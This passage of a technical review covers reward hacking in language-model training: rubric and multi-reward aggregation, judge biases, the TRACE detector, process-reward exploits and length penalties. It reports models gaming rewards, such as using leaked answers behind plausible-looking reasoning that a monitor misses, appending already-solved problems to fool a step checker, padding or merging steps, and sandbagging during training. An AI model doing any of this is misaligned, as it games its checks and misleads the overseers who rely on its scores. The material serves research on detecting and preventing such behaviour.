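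In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues estimate the threshold from ten sampled responses per prompt and replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve. They applied the method while models generated text, without retraining them. With one common decoding method, average reward rose in all four settings, including from 3.26 to 3.40 in one and from 2.97 to 3.29 in another. But the same reward model both guided and scored the text, so these gains aren't evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. GPT-4 rated the shaped responses as better than or equal to the unshaped ones in about 67% of comparisons. Because that figure includes ties, it doesn't show how often the shaped response was better.

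### Requirements, costs and blind spots

The methods change different parts of the process, so a developer could combine several, as Coste and colleagues did with ensembles and a KL penalty. The last column of the table lists the main measures used for each method's reported gains.

| Method | What the developer needs to know | Extra cost | Errors it misses | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
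| Ensemble | How to weight disagreement, if using the variance penalty | Training and running several reward models, or several heads | Errors that all members share | Gold reward model, larger reward model, judge model |
| Weight averaging | Nothing beyond the comparisons | Training several reward models, running one | Errors that all members share | GPT-4, in Miao and colleagues' tests |
| *ODIN* | That raters overvalue length | One extra head | Overvalued features other than length | Judge model's score at different lengths |
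| InfoRM with distance penalty | What normal reference responses look like | An encoder and a distance calculation | Biases that predict raters' choices, exploits that look normal | GPT-4, reward-model benchmarks |
| Gradient penalty | How strong to make the penalty | About 1% more time per step in one experiment | Errors that cover a broad range of similar outputs | Exact answers, gold reward model for resets, GPT-4.1-Nano |
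| IR³ | 100 to 500 examples of hacking | About 5 to 50 GPU-hours for the repair | Kinds of hacking without examples | Gold reward, refusal rates |
| Leader–follower shaping | The user's true utility | About 0.03 seconds per 128-token response with one decoding method | Any error in the learned reward | The guiding reward model, GPT-4 |

Eisenstein and colleagues first scored their policies with a larger reward model. It had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models used to optimize the policies and might have made the same mistakes, so they added a judge model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Several of the other studies would be stronger with this check. A separate judge can expose errors that come from one set of preference data, but not a bias toward confident or tidy answers that it shares with the raters.

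## Training experiments with rubrics and several reward signals

A developer can read a rubric and see what earns a reward, which is hard to do with a learned reward model. But GRPO needs one number for each response, so the developer has to combine the rubric scores into a total. In several experiments from 2026, combining the scores caused much of the damage.

### How developers build a rubric reward

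Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. They gave the model a reference answer with each question. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, and the model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but a safe first dose is about 150. Applying the formula and recommending about 150 are both essential criteria. Explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction is an important criterion, and interpreting one of the test results is an optional one.

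During training, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in one of two ways. In the explicit version, it marked each criterion separately, and the reward was the usual weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoided pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the implicit version, it read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

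The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a single rating given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A further experiment on HealthBench varied what the judge could see, with the judge giving one overall rating in every reported case.

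| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The gain therefore came from telling the judge what to look for, not from giving the policy several numbers. This fits the formal argument that a single number can reflect many qualities. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria. In another test, the full rubrics gave 37.2%, and using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, so the chosen weights didn't help.

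GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final HealthBench responses, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would also have scored well on HealthBench. The multiple-choice test is better evidence of real improvement, but the gain there was much smaller.

### Ten criteria and one wrong answer

Suppose a medical rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, one of which is a correct diagnosis. One response gets the diagnosis wrong but meets the other nine criteria, so it scores 0.9. Another gets the diagnosis right in two terse sentences, meets six of the other criteria and scores 0.7. Training on this reward would favour the wrong answer. The developer can change the ranking without changing the list:

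| Combining rule | Wrong answer | Correct but terse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis has a weight of 5 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Diagnosis required | 0 | 0.70 |
| Constraint, multiplier of 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Constraint, multiplier of 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

If the diagnosis has a weight of w, the wrong answer scores 9/(w + 9) and the correct one scores (w + 6)/(w + 9), so the correct answer scores higher when w is above 3. A weight of 5 is enough for this pair, but a response with only the right diagnosis would then score 0.36, still below the wrong answer. Only a weight above 9 ranks every response with the correct diagnosis above every response with a wrong one.

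A required threshold gives zero to any response that fails the diagnosis. The threshold has to apply to the diagnosis criterion, because a pass mark of 0.8 for the total score would accept the wrong answer and reject the correct one. But the policy may learn more slowly. If it gets the diagnosis right 5% of the time, 44% of groups of sixteen responses contain no correct diagnosis. Every response in such a group scores zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group, even about the other nine criteria.

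A constraint applies to the policy's average behaviour rather than to each response. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual form, in which training maximises one main reward and keeps the others above set minimums. Here, the main reward could be the share of the nine other criteria that a response meets, and the constraint could be that at least 90% of responses give a correct diagnosis. Training adds a multiplier to the reward of every response with a correct diagnosis, and raises the multiplier while fewer than 90% of diagnoses are correct. The correct answer earns a higher reward than the wrong one once the multiplier passes 1/3, which is equivalent to a weight of 3. The constraint is therefore a weight that training adjusts automatically. Once 90% of diagnoses are correct, the policy has no further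 incentive to correct the rest.

### Rewarding a component only up to a set level

Constrained RLHF also has another meaning. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a reward model of people's judgements.) Instead of setting a minimum for a reward, the developer stops rewarding a component once it passes a set level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of this method, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023:

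1. Train a policy to maximise a reward model's score without a KL penalty.
2. Score the policy with a gold reward model throughout training, and note the proxy score at which the gold score stops improving. This is the proxy point.
3. Repeat the process several times and keep the most cautious proxy point.
4. Train a new policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

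In the ten-criteria example, suppose that meeting more than five of the nine secondary criteria doesn't indicate higher quality. If the developer gives points for at most five of them, the wrong answer scores 5 and the correct one scores 6, including 1 for the diagnosis. The cap reverses their ranking without giving the diagnosis extra weight.

To find the right level, the developer needs a gold scorer or another measure of quality they trust more than the reward. The proxy point may also differ between models and sets of prompts.

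### Biases and mistakes in the judge

Even a well-chosen rule depends on the judge's scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a known bias into the judging to see when a policy would discover it. One judge scored each response against the rubric. Another looked for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward when it found that feature. The rubric score without this bonus served as a proxy for true quality.

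They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks with four such features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy did not exploit the bonus, perhaps because the feature was too rare in its responses.

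The exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. To explain the difference, Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how often each feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses and below 1 if it is more common in poor ones. On the instruction-following task, exploitation began earlier for features with higher ratios: at step 116 for certain words (1.09), step 301 for the rigid format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). The medical runs followed the same pattern. This makes sense because GRPO reinforces whole responses, including their useless features. With only six runs, though, the pattern could be partly due to chance.

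The damage depended on which feature the bonus rewarded. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, and training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Policies also exploit mistakes that nobody planted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how often a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected the training judge's decision to mark a previously unmet criterion as met. On medical questions, the rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

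The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the response didn't state, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. A developer can reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria, although this makes the rubric longer.

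### What the list leaves out

A better judge doesn't help with qualities missing from the rubric. In the same study's medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

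One likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain and 8.6% was on errors and other things it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. This is a correlation, since the study did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

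Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to correct the imbalance without adding criteria. They call the usual rubric score recall, because it measures how much of the desired content a response includes. To this they add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct:

1. A model divides the response into units of about one sentence.
2. For each criterion, a grader identifies the sentences that help to meet it. These sentences share one credit equally, so if three sentences make the same point, each gets a third.
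3. The grader sets a minimum credit, and sentences below it count as unnecessary.
4. The grader separately checks whether each sentence is correct.

The reward is a harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, which is 2PR/(P + R) when the two have equal weight. In the ten-criteria example, suppose 30% of the wrong answer's sentences are necessary and correct, compared with 80% of the terse answer's. The wrong answer now scores 0.45 and the terse, correct one 0.75. High recall can't make up for very low precision, though it could if the reward were the sum of the two.

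Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and asked GPT-5.4, which did not see the rubric, to choose between the trained and untrained models' responses. Training on recall alone gave win rates of 10.6% on medical test questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. Adding precision raised these to 68.0% and 74.1%, with similar recall. In one comparison, responses were also 2.6 times shorter.

This method still depends on the rubric, because a sentence earns credit only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric did not list a rare side effect, a correct warning about it would count as unnecessary and lower the score. The candidate graders also judged necessity less reliably than correctness, and agreed only moderately with stronger models about what was necessary.

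### When a sum rewards the easiest criteria

Adding criteria covers more qualities, but it also gives the policy more easy ways to gain reward, because a weighted sum gives the same reward for meeting a criterion however hard it is to meet. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that fuller rubrics produced better scores, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how adding criteria can go wrong when a few matter far more than the others.

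The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using a weighted sum as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness measures whether the main decision was right for the patient, based on physicians' criteria held out from training. In one response, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. When the user wrote only that a baby had a fever, the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

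The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's responses to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points. Developers could run similar checks on any rubric before training on it.

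Shortening responses by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the main problem. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty also stopped the model from learning. Changing how the criteria were combined had a larger effect. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit only if a response met every criterion in a group, they recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Giving the judge the whole list and asking for one score recovered nearly 40%.

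Grouping helps because it gives the policy more reward for improving on difficult criteria than on easy ones. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time and the difficult one 20% of the time, independently. If the reward is the sum of the three scores, improving on any criterion by 10 percentage points adds the same expected reward. If the policy gets credit only for meeting all three, that improvement on the difficult criterion raises its chance of credit by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 percentage points. On an easy one, it raises the chance by only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.8 points.

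The study's full method, called protocol-level rubrics, uses two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care. Appropriateness reached 36.8, and the score on the detailed rubrics rose to 35.0. Both were higher than with the sum, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one by passing others. Fine-tuning on example responses, without reinforcement learning, left appropriateness above the untrained model's level, so training on this material does not inevitably cause the collapse.

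### Correctness, format and length

The same problem can arise with three rewards that are each accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the model had learned to write short wrong answers in the required format.

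The held-out measure was accuracy on three sets of test problems, which needs no judge model. Average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterwards. Raising the weight on correctness to 1.5 and lowering the weights on format and length to 0.75 each improved the result only to 45.9%. With those weights, a wrong answer with the right format and length still earned 1.5, the same as a correct answer with the wrong format and length.

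Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, raising the weight of a reward whose average is low, unstable or no longer improving. Suppose the correctness reward averages 0.30 and the other two average 0.95. If only how low each average is counts, their formula gives correctness a weight of about 2.4 and each of the others about 0.3. A correct but untidy answer then gets a reward of 2.4, and a tidy but wrong one gets 0.6. With this method, average accuracy rose to 60.7%.

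They explain the failure as a trap in which most responses are short and wrong, so few groups contain a correct one to reinforce and training can't reach responses that would earn all three rewards. That may account for the sudden drop. But on AIME, the hardest test set, the policy trained with equal weights earned an average total reward of about 1.9, while the more accurate policy earned about 1.2. Difficult problems need long reasoning, which often hit the length limit and lost the rewards for format and length as well as the one for correctness. Under equal weights, short wrong answers therefore earned more on these problems than long attempts at a correct answer, so the weights were wrong for the task.

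The severity also depended on the training algorithm and the model. With PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, equal weights left Qwen's average accuracy at 54.3%, close to where it started. A weaker mathematics model improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under equal weights.

Before joint training begins, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) tests each reward alone, measures how much drift it causes, and uses the results to choose a trusted signal as an anchor. It also points out that balancing the measured rewards well is not enough, because all of them may differ from the true reward. Adaptive weights have the same limitation, since they will put more weight on a reward that scores low because its checker is faulty.

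### Equal weights without equal influence

Weights have their intended effect only if the judge uses each criterion's scale in the same way. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study judges that give each criterion a continuous score, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They define a criterion's gain as its average score when a response meets it minus its average score when a response doesn't. If naming the right drug has a gain of 30 and giving the right dose has a gain of 10, the drug has three times as much influence on the total, even with equal weights.

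Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the results worse, even with true labels for each criterion, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of response groups that the judge Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. For example, a typical error of 5 is a sixth of a gain of 30 but half of a gain of 10.

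Converting each score to a yes or no did far worse, getting 31.4% of groups correct on the first dataset, partly because it produced many ties. Fan and colleagues propose limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses. This gave the best rankings among the methods they compared, and they report that it also produced the best writing score when used as a training reward.

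Most of this evidence is about ranking finished responses, not training. The true ranking in these tests was also based on the number of criteria each response actually met. By that standard, the wrong answer in the ten-criteria example ranks above the correct one, so a method could match this ranking perfectly and still reward the wrong answer.

### Changing the criteria at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, without changing the criteria's weights. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion every time, such as opening each answer with a summary. They score all responses in a GRPO group against the same reduced list, so the scores remain comparable.

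GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per token, provided scores on separate benchmarks as a proxy for true quality. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% on medical questions around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it rose to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for this model size, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

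| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline in scores but did not stop it, and it hardly changed the peak scores. On science questions, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given 67.5%, well above the late scores with dropout. But to find that point, a developer has to pay for a better judge.

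The improvement is limited because dropout doesn't change which responses earn more reward on average. If five of the ten criteria in the earlier example remain at each step, the wrong answer still scores higher in 68% of draws, the correct one scores higher in 6%, and the two tie in the rest. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO's rescaling, dropout only multiplies the expected advantage by a constant. Its effect comes from the noise it adds, which is greatest for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

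Duplicate criteria weaken even this effect. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's score further.

### Whether models can write good rubrics

People can't write a separate rubric for each of tens of thousands of prompts, so most of these studies had models write them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much using model-written rubrics affects judging. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one. Experts then wrote a rubric for each task from the instructions alone, usually with four to six yes-or-no checks.

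Model judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the preferred response about 58% of the time. The same kinds of judge did much better with the experts' rubrics, and Zhang and colleagues report a 27% gap in accuracy. More computation during judging helped with the experts' rubrics, but helped little with the models' own. The models were good at turning explicit instructions into checks, but often missed unstated requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include places to rest, even if the user doesn't mention them.

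These pairs were deliberately difficult. In many, the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had neater formatting, or had a more confident tone. The gap may therefore be smaller on ordinary responses. But reinforcement learning tends to produce long, polished responses like these, so the difficult cases may matter more for training than their share of ordinary output suggests.

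Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, found that a policy trained with a model's rubrics scored 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% with human-written rubrics. Their model had seen a reference answer for each question, whereas the models in *RubricBench* had only the instructions. When the same model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the policy scored 32.4%. So a model may be able to write a good rubric when someone has already supplied a good answer, but developers are least likely to have one for the open-ended tasks where they most need rubrics.

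### Judges as the standard of quality

Language models supplied most of the evidence about true quality in these experiments, except on the mathematics and multiple-choice tests. Physicians wrote some of the held-out criteria, but models decided whether the responses met them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models, given no rubric, compared responses from trained and untrained models. Both usually preferred the untrained model on medical questions, but they disagreed on science questions, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 90.3%. The choice of judge therefore determined whether training appeared to have helped on science questions.

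*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a measure that requires no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable those responses are with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and when the training judge was weak, both stopped improving at about the same time. The measure could therefore help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a quality that the rubric leaves out.

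The same study found that each of the panel's three judges agreed with human experts in medicine and science on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other. But the panel may still share mistakes with the training judges. The main evidence that training on the rubrics made the responses worse is the panel's overall preference for the untrained model, and agreement on individual criteria doesn't establish that people would share that preference.

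## Experiments that measure or reward effort

The rubric experiments scored finished responses, so a model that copied an answer could earn as much as one that worked it out. Other researchers have tried to measure or reward the work behind an answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduces TRACE, a method that estimates how early in its written reasoning a model could already have earned the reward. The premise is that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than the task, so a model that exploits one should need little of its reasoning. For each response, the method has five steps:

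1. Cut off the reasoning at several points, for example after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the text.
2. At each point, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, which forces the model to answer at once.
3. Estimate the expected reward of these early answers. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers and took the share that earned the reward. For code, they took one answer and the share of tests it passed, or full reward if it exploited a loophole in the scorer.
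4. Plot the expected reward against the share of reasoning used. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. Flag the response if its score is above the average for the same model before reward training.

The expected reward in step 3 is the proxy reward, including any flaws, so the method does not need the true reward. For example, here are the curves for two responses that both earn full reward in the end:

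| Share of reasoning used | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Uses a leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

When straight lines connect the points, the area under each quarter of the curve is 0.25 times the average of the values at its two ends. If the model averaged 0.40 before reward training, TRACE would flag only the second response, even if both responses were the same length.

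### Tests with planted loopholes

The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models on tasks with four planted loopholes. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as the problem's number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. One set of coding prompts included the solution, with an instruction that the model should not use it and should admit it if it did. In the other coding set, the checker accepted any program that contained the keyword "else".

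The researchers identified the responses that depended on a loophole by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one or by rescoring the response with a sound checker. They then compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that classified the reasoning as genuine or not. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector flags every exploit and nothing else.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached almost 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained the leak, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

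The monitor failed because the reasoning looked sound. In a problem about a knight on a chessboard, one model calculated an answer of 2, then produced an argument for 0, the leaked answer. Models trained with the negative-number loophole sometimes solved the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the result.

The length of the reasoning also could not be used to detect the exploits, because it changed in much the same way during training whether or not a model was exploiting a loophole. The TRACE score rose only for models that exploited one.

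Reading the models' reasoning was a better way to detect the shortcut when using it took some work. In one experiment, the leaked answer was a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn to use it but ended with about the same reward. The largest monitor could usually catch models using the shortcut because they wrote out the calculation. TRACE and a monitor may therefore catch different exploits.

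The researchers also present TRACE as a way to discover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and the model correctly identified the leaked problem numbers. But their prompt had already told the model that the exploits typically involved hints at the start of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method would find a loophole nobody suspected. Sorting by TRACE score did help, since the same comparison failed when the groups were based on the monitor's verdicts.

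TRACE needs a starting model that does not already exploit the loophole, because earlier exploits would raise the threshold. It also needs visible reasoning. In one coding experiment, the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning, so neither method could assess it. A model that habitually writes too much on easy problems would get a high score without cheating. The planted loopholes were simple, and the researchers expect real ones to be harder to detect. They warn against using the score as a training reward because a model might learn to exploit loopholes in a way that earns the reward only after the full reasoning, though they did not test this.

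TRACE looks for shortcuts that succeed, but low effort can also lead to failure. Researchers have found that models trained to underperform can withhold ability during reinforcement learning.

### What step scores add

A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a correct derivation and a lucky guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) notes that under this reward, guessing an answer and then verifying it always beats giving up. It conjectures that this is why models take shortcuts on science problems, and suggests that developers penalise the process as well as the outcome. The paper does not test this explanation by training a model.

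Developers can use a process reward model to score each step of a written solution. When every attempt at a problem fails, the policy learns nothing from an outcome reward, but step scores can distinguish an attempt with nine sound steps and a mistake at the end from one that went wrong immediately. They can also lower the reward for a correct answer that followed from an invalid step.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of step reward in which each step earns the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. A step with a probability of 95% earns −0.05, and one with 50% earns −0.69. If training adds up these rewards, five steps at 95% earn −0.26 and ten earn −0.51, so the policy can improve its total by writing fewer steps. The same work warns that a scorer may favour plausible steps over valid ones, and the policy could then learn to sound correct while becoming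 less reliable.

### Training on a step checker's verdict

Labelling each step of a solution by hand is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used human-labelled dataset took 800,000 judgements to cover 12,000 problems. Instead of using human labels, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on whether each step was correct. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter checker on the results.

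On a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, this checker scored 67.5, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a model that was given the correct answers. Rahman and colleagues explain that having the answers biased the labelling model, which tended to accept flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

They used the checkers as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model:

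| Reward | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| Correct final answer | 43.9% |
| Checker that judges each step | 44.1% |
| Checker that explains each judgement first | 47.4% |

The best checker therefore did better than an exact comparison with the known answer. But the policy received only the checker's final verdict on each solution, and every token in the solution got the same advantage. The result supports examining the steps before giving a verdict, but it is little evidence for or against rewarding each step separately. The margin was also small, at one problem on each of the two 30-problem AIME competition sets.

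### How policies exploited the step scores

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewards that used the step judgements directly. One based 60% of the reward on the overall verdict and 40% on the share of steps that the checker marked correct. A failed solution with three correct steps and one wrong one earns 0.4 × 3/4, or 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 19 trivial ones, the same solution earns 0.4 × 19/20, or 0.38. Policies did learn to break simple operations into many small steps, and this reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

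Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Policies learned to put the whole solution into one step, which earned a full point instead of a fraction. Both formulas rewarded policies for changing the number of steps, a layout choice that need not reflect the quality of the reasoning.

A third exploit made even the overall verdict wrong. Policies ended their solutions with an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The checker assessed that problem instead and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Strict answer-format rules prevented this.

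The most accurate method used the step judgements as a filter, reinforcing only the correct steps of successful solutions and discouraging only the incorrect steps of failed ones. Its average accuracy on three of the tests was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for the answer check. The method needed a penalty on extra steps, because without one, policies wrote such long solutions that the checker missed most of the errors.

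A step score is therefore another proxy, and it can be badly wrong. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a process reward model that gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites earlier work that found such models often rely on superficial consistency instead of following the reasoning.

One precaution is to make credit for the reasoning depend on the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method that does this for programming tasks, based on the result of running the code. This stops a policy from earning credit for fluent reasoning that leads to broken code. But it also discards what the policy could have learned from step scores on failed attempts, and it doesn't stop exploits that pass the tests. Step scores also reflect only what the model wrote. When a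 model in the TRACE experiments added a minus sign to a normal solution, every step before the last could have been valid.

### Penalties on the length of reasoning

Long reasoning uses a lot of computation, so developers often reward models for keeping it short. In the standard version, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − γ × (number of tokens)

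where γ is a small number that is meant to keep length from dominating the reward. With GRPO, a small γ doesn't always do this. Suppose all four attempts at an easy problem are correct, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 3,000. If γ is 0.0001, they earn 0.9 and 0.7, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If γ is ten times smaller, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.97, but the advantages are still +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training discourages the longer correct answers as strongly as it would discourage wrong ones if half the attempts had failed.

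When only one attempt in four succeeds on a hard problem, that attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 regardless of its length. The pressure to be brief therefore comes mainly from problems the model already solves, and the habit may carry over to problems that need long reasoning. *Think Dense, Not Long* also identifies a mismatch between the penalty and problem difficulty as one reason simple length penalties often lower accuracy.

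When γ is large, a long correct answer earns hardly more than a wrong one. At γ = 0.0003, for example, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns only 0.1. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model to solve the problem. Its reward adds a length term to the 1 for a correct answer instead of subtracting a length term, so correct answers still earn much more than wrong ones.

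In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the length of the whole response shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average, but accuracy on one mathematics test fell by 3.9%. The paper attributes this drop to the removal of necessary steps along with unnecessary ones. A fixed penalty for every step badly damaged performance on the difficult AIME problems. The paper's own method, which assigns the penalty step by step, reached an average accuracy of 53.4%. An even split of the penalty across steps gave the same accuracy, but the paper's method reduced the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486.

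Other methods protect accuracy by changing when the penalty applies. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy, and another that rewards brevity only on problems where every attempt was correct. These methods control how much the model writes, which affects cost, but the TRACE results suggest that they control effort poorly, because a model can use a leaked answer and still write reasoning of normal length.

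### Paying a provider for the better model

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) applies contract theory to language models more literally, with real payments. The agent is a company that sells access to models, and the principal is its customer. The customer pays a fixed price per token for the company's best model, but the company can secretly use a cheaper one and keep the difference. The customer may not notice, because outputs vary anyway.

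The proposed remedy is to pay according to an automatic quality score. For code that either passes or fails its tests, the best contract pays nothing for a failure. The payment for a pass must be large enough to make the better model more profitable:

payment per pass ≥ (difference in cost) / (difference in pass rate)

Suppose the better model costs 3 cents per task and passes 60% of the time, while the cheaper one costs 1 cent and passes 50% of the time. The better model costs 2 cents more and raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, so the customer must pay 20 cents per pass (2/0.1) to make it worth using. The customer then pays an average of 12 cents per task for work that costs the company 3 cents. If the cheaper model passed only 40% of the time, 10 cents per pass would be enough.

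Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from the benchmark results of CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Payments had to be higher on the easier of the two programming benchmarks, because the largest model's advantage was smaller there. If the customer knew only an upper limit on the difference in cost, payments rose by about 15% on both benchmarks.

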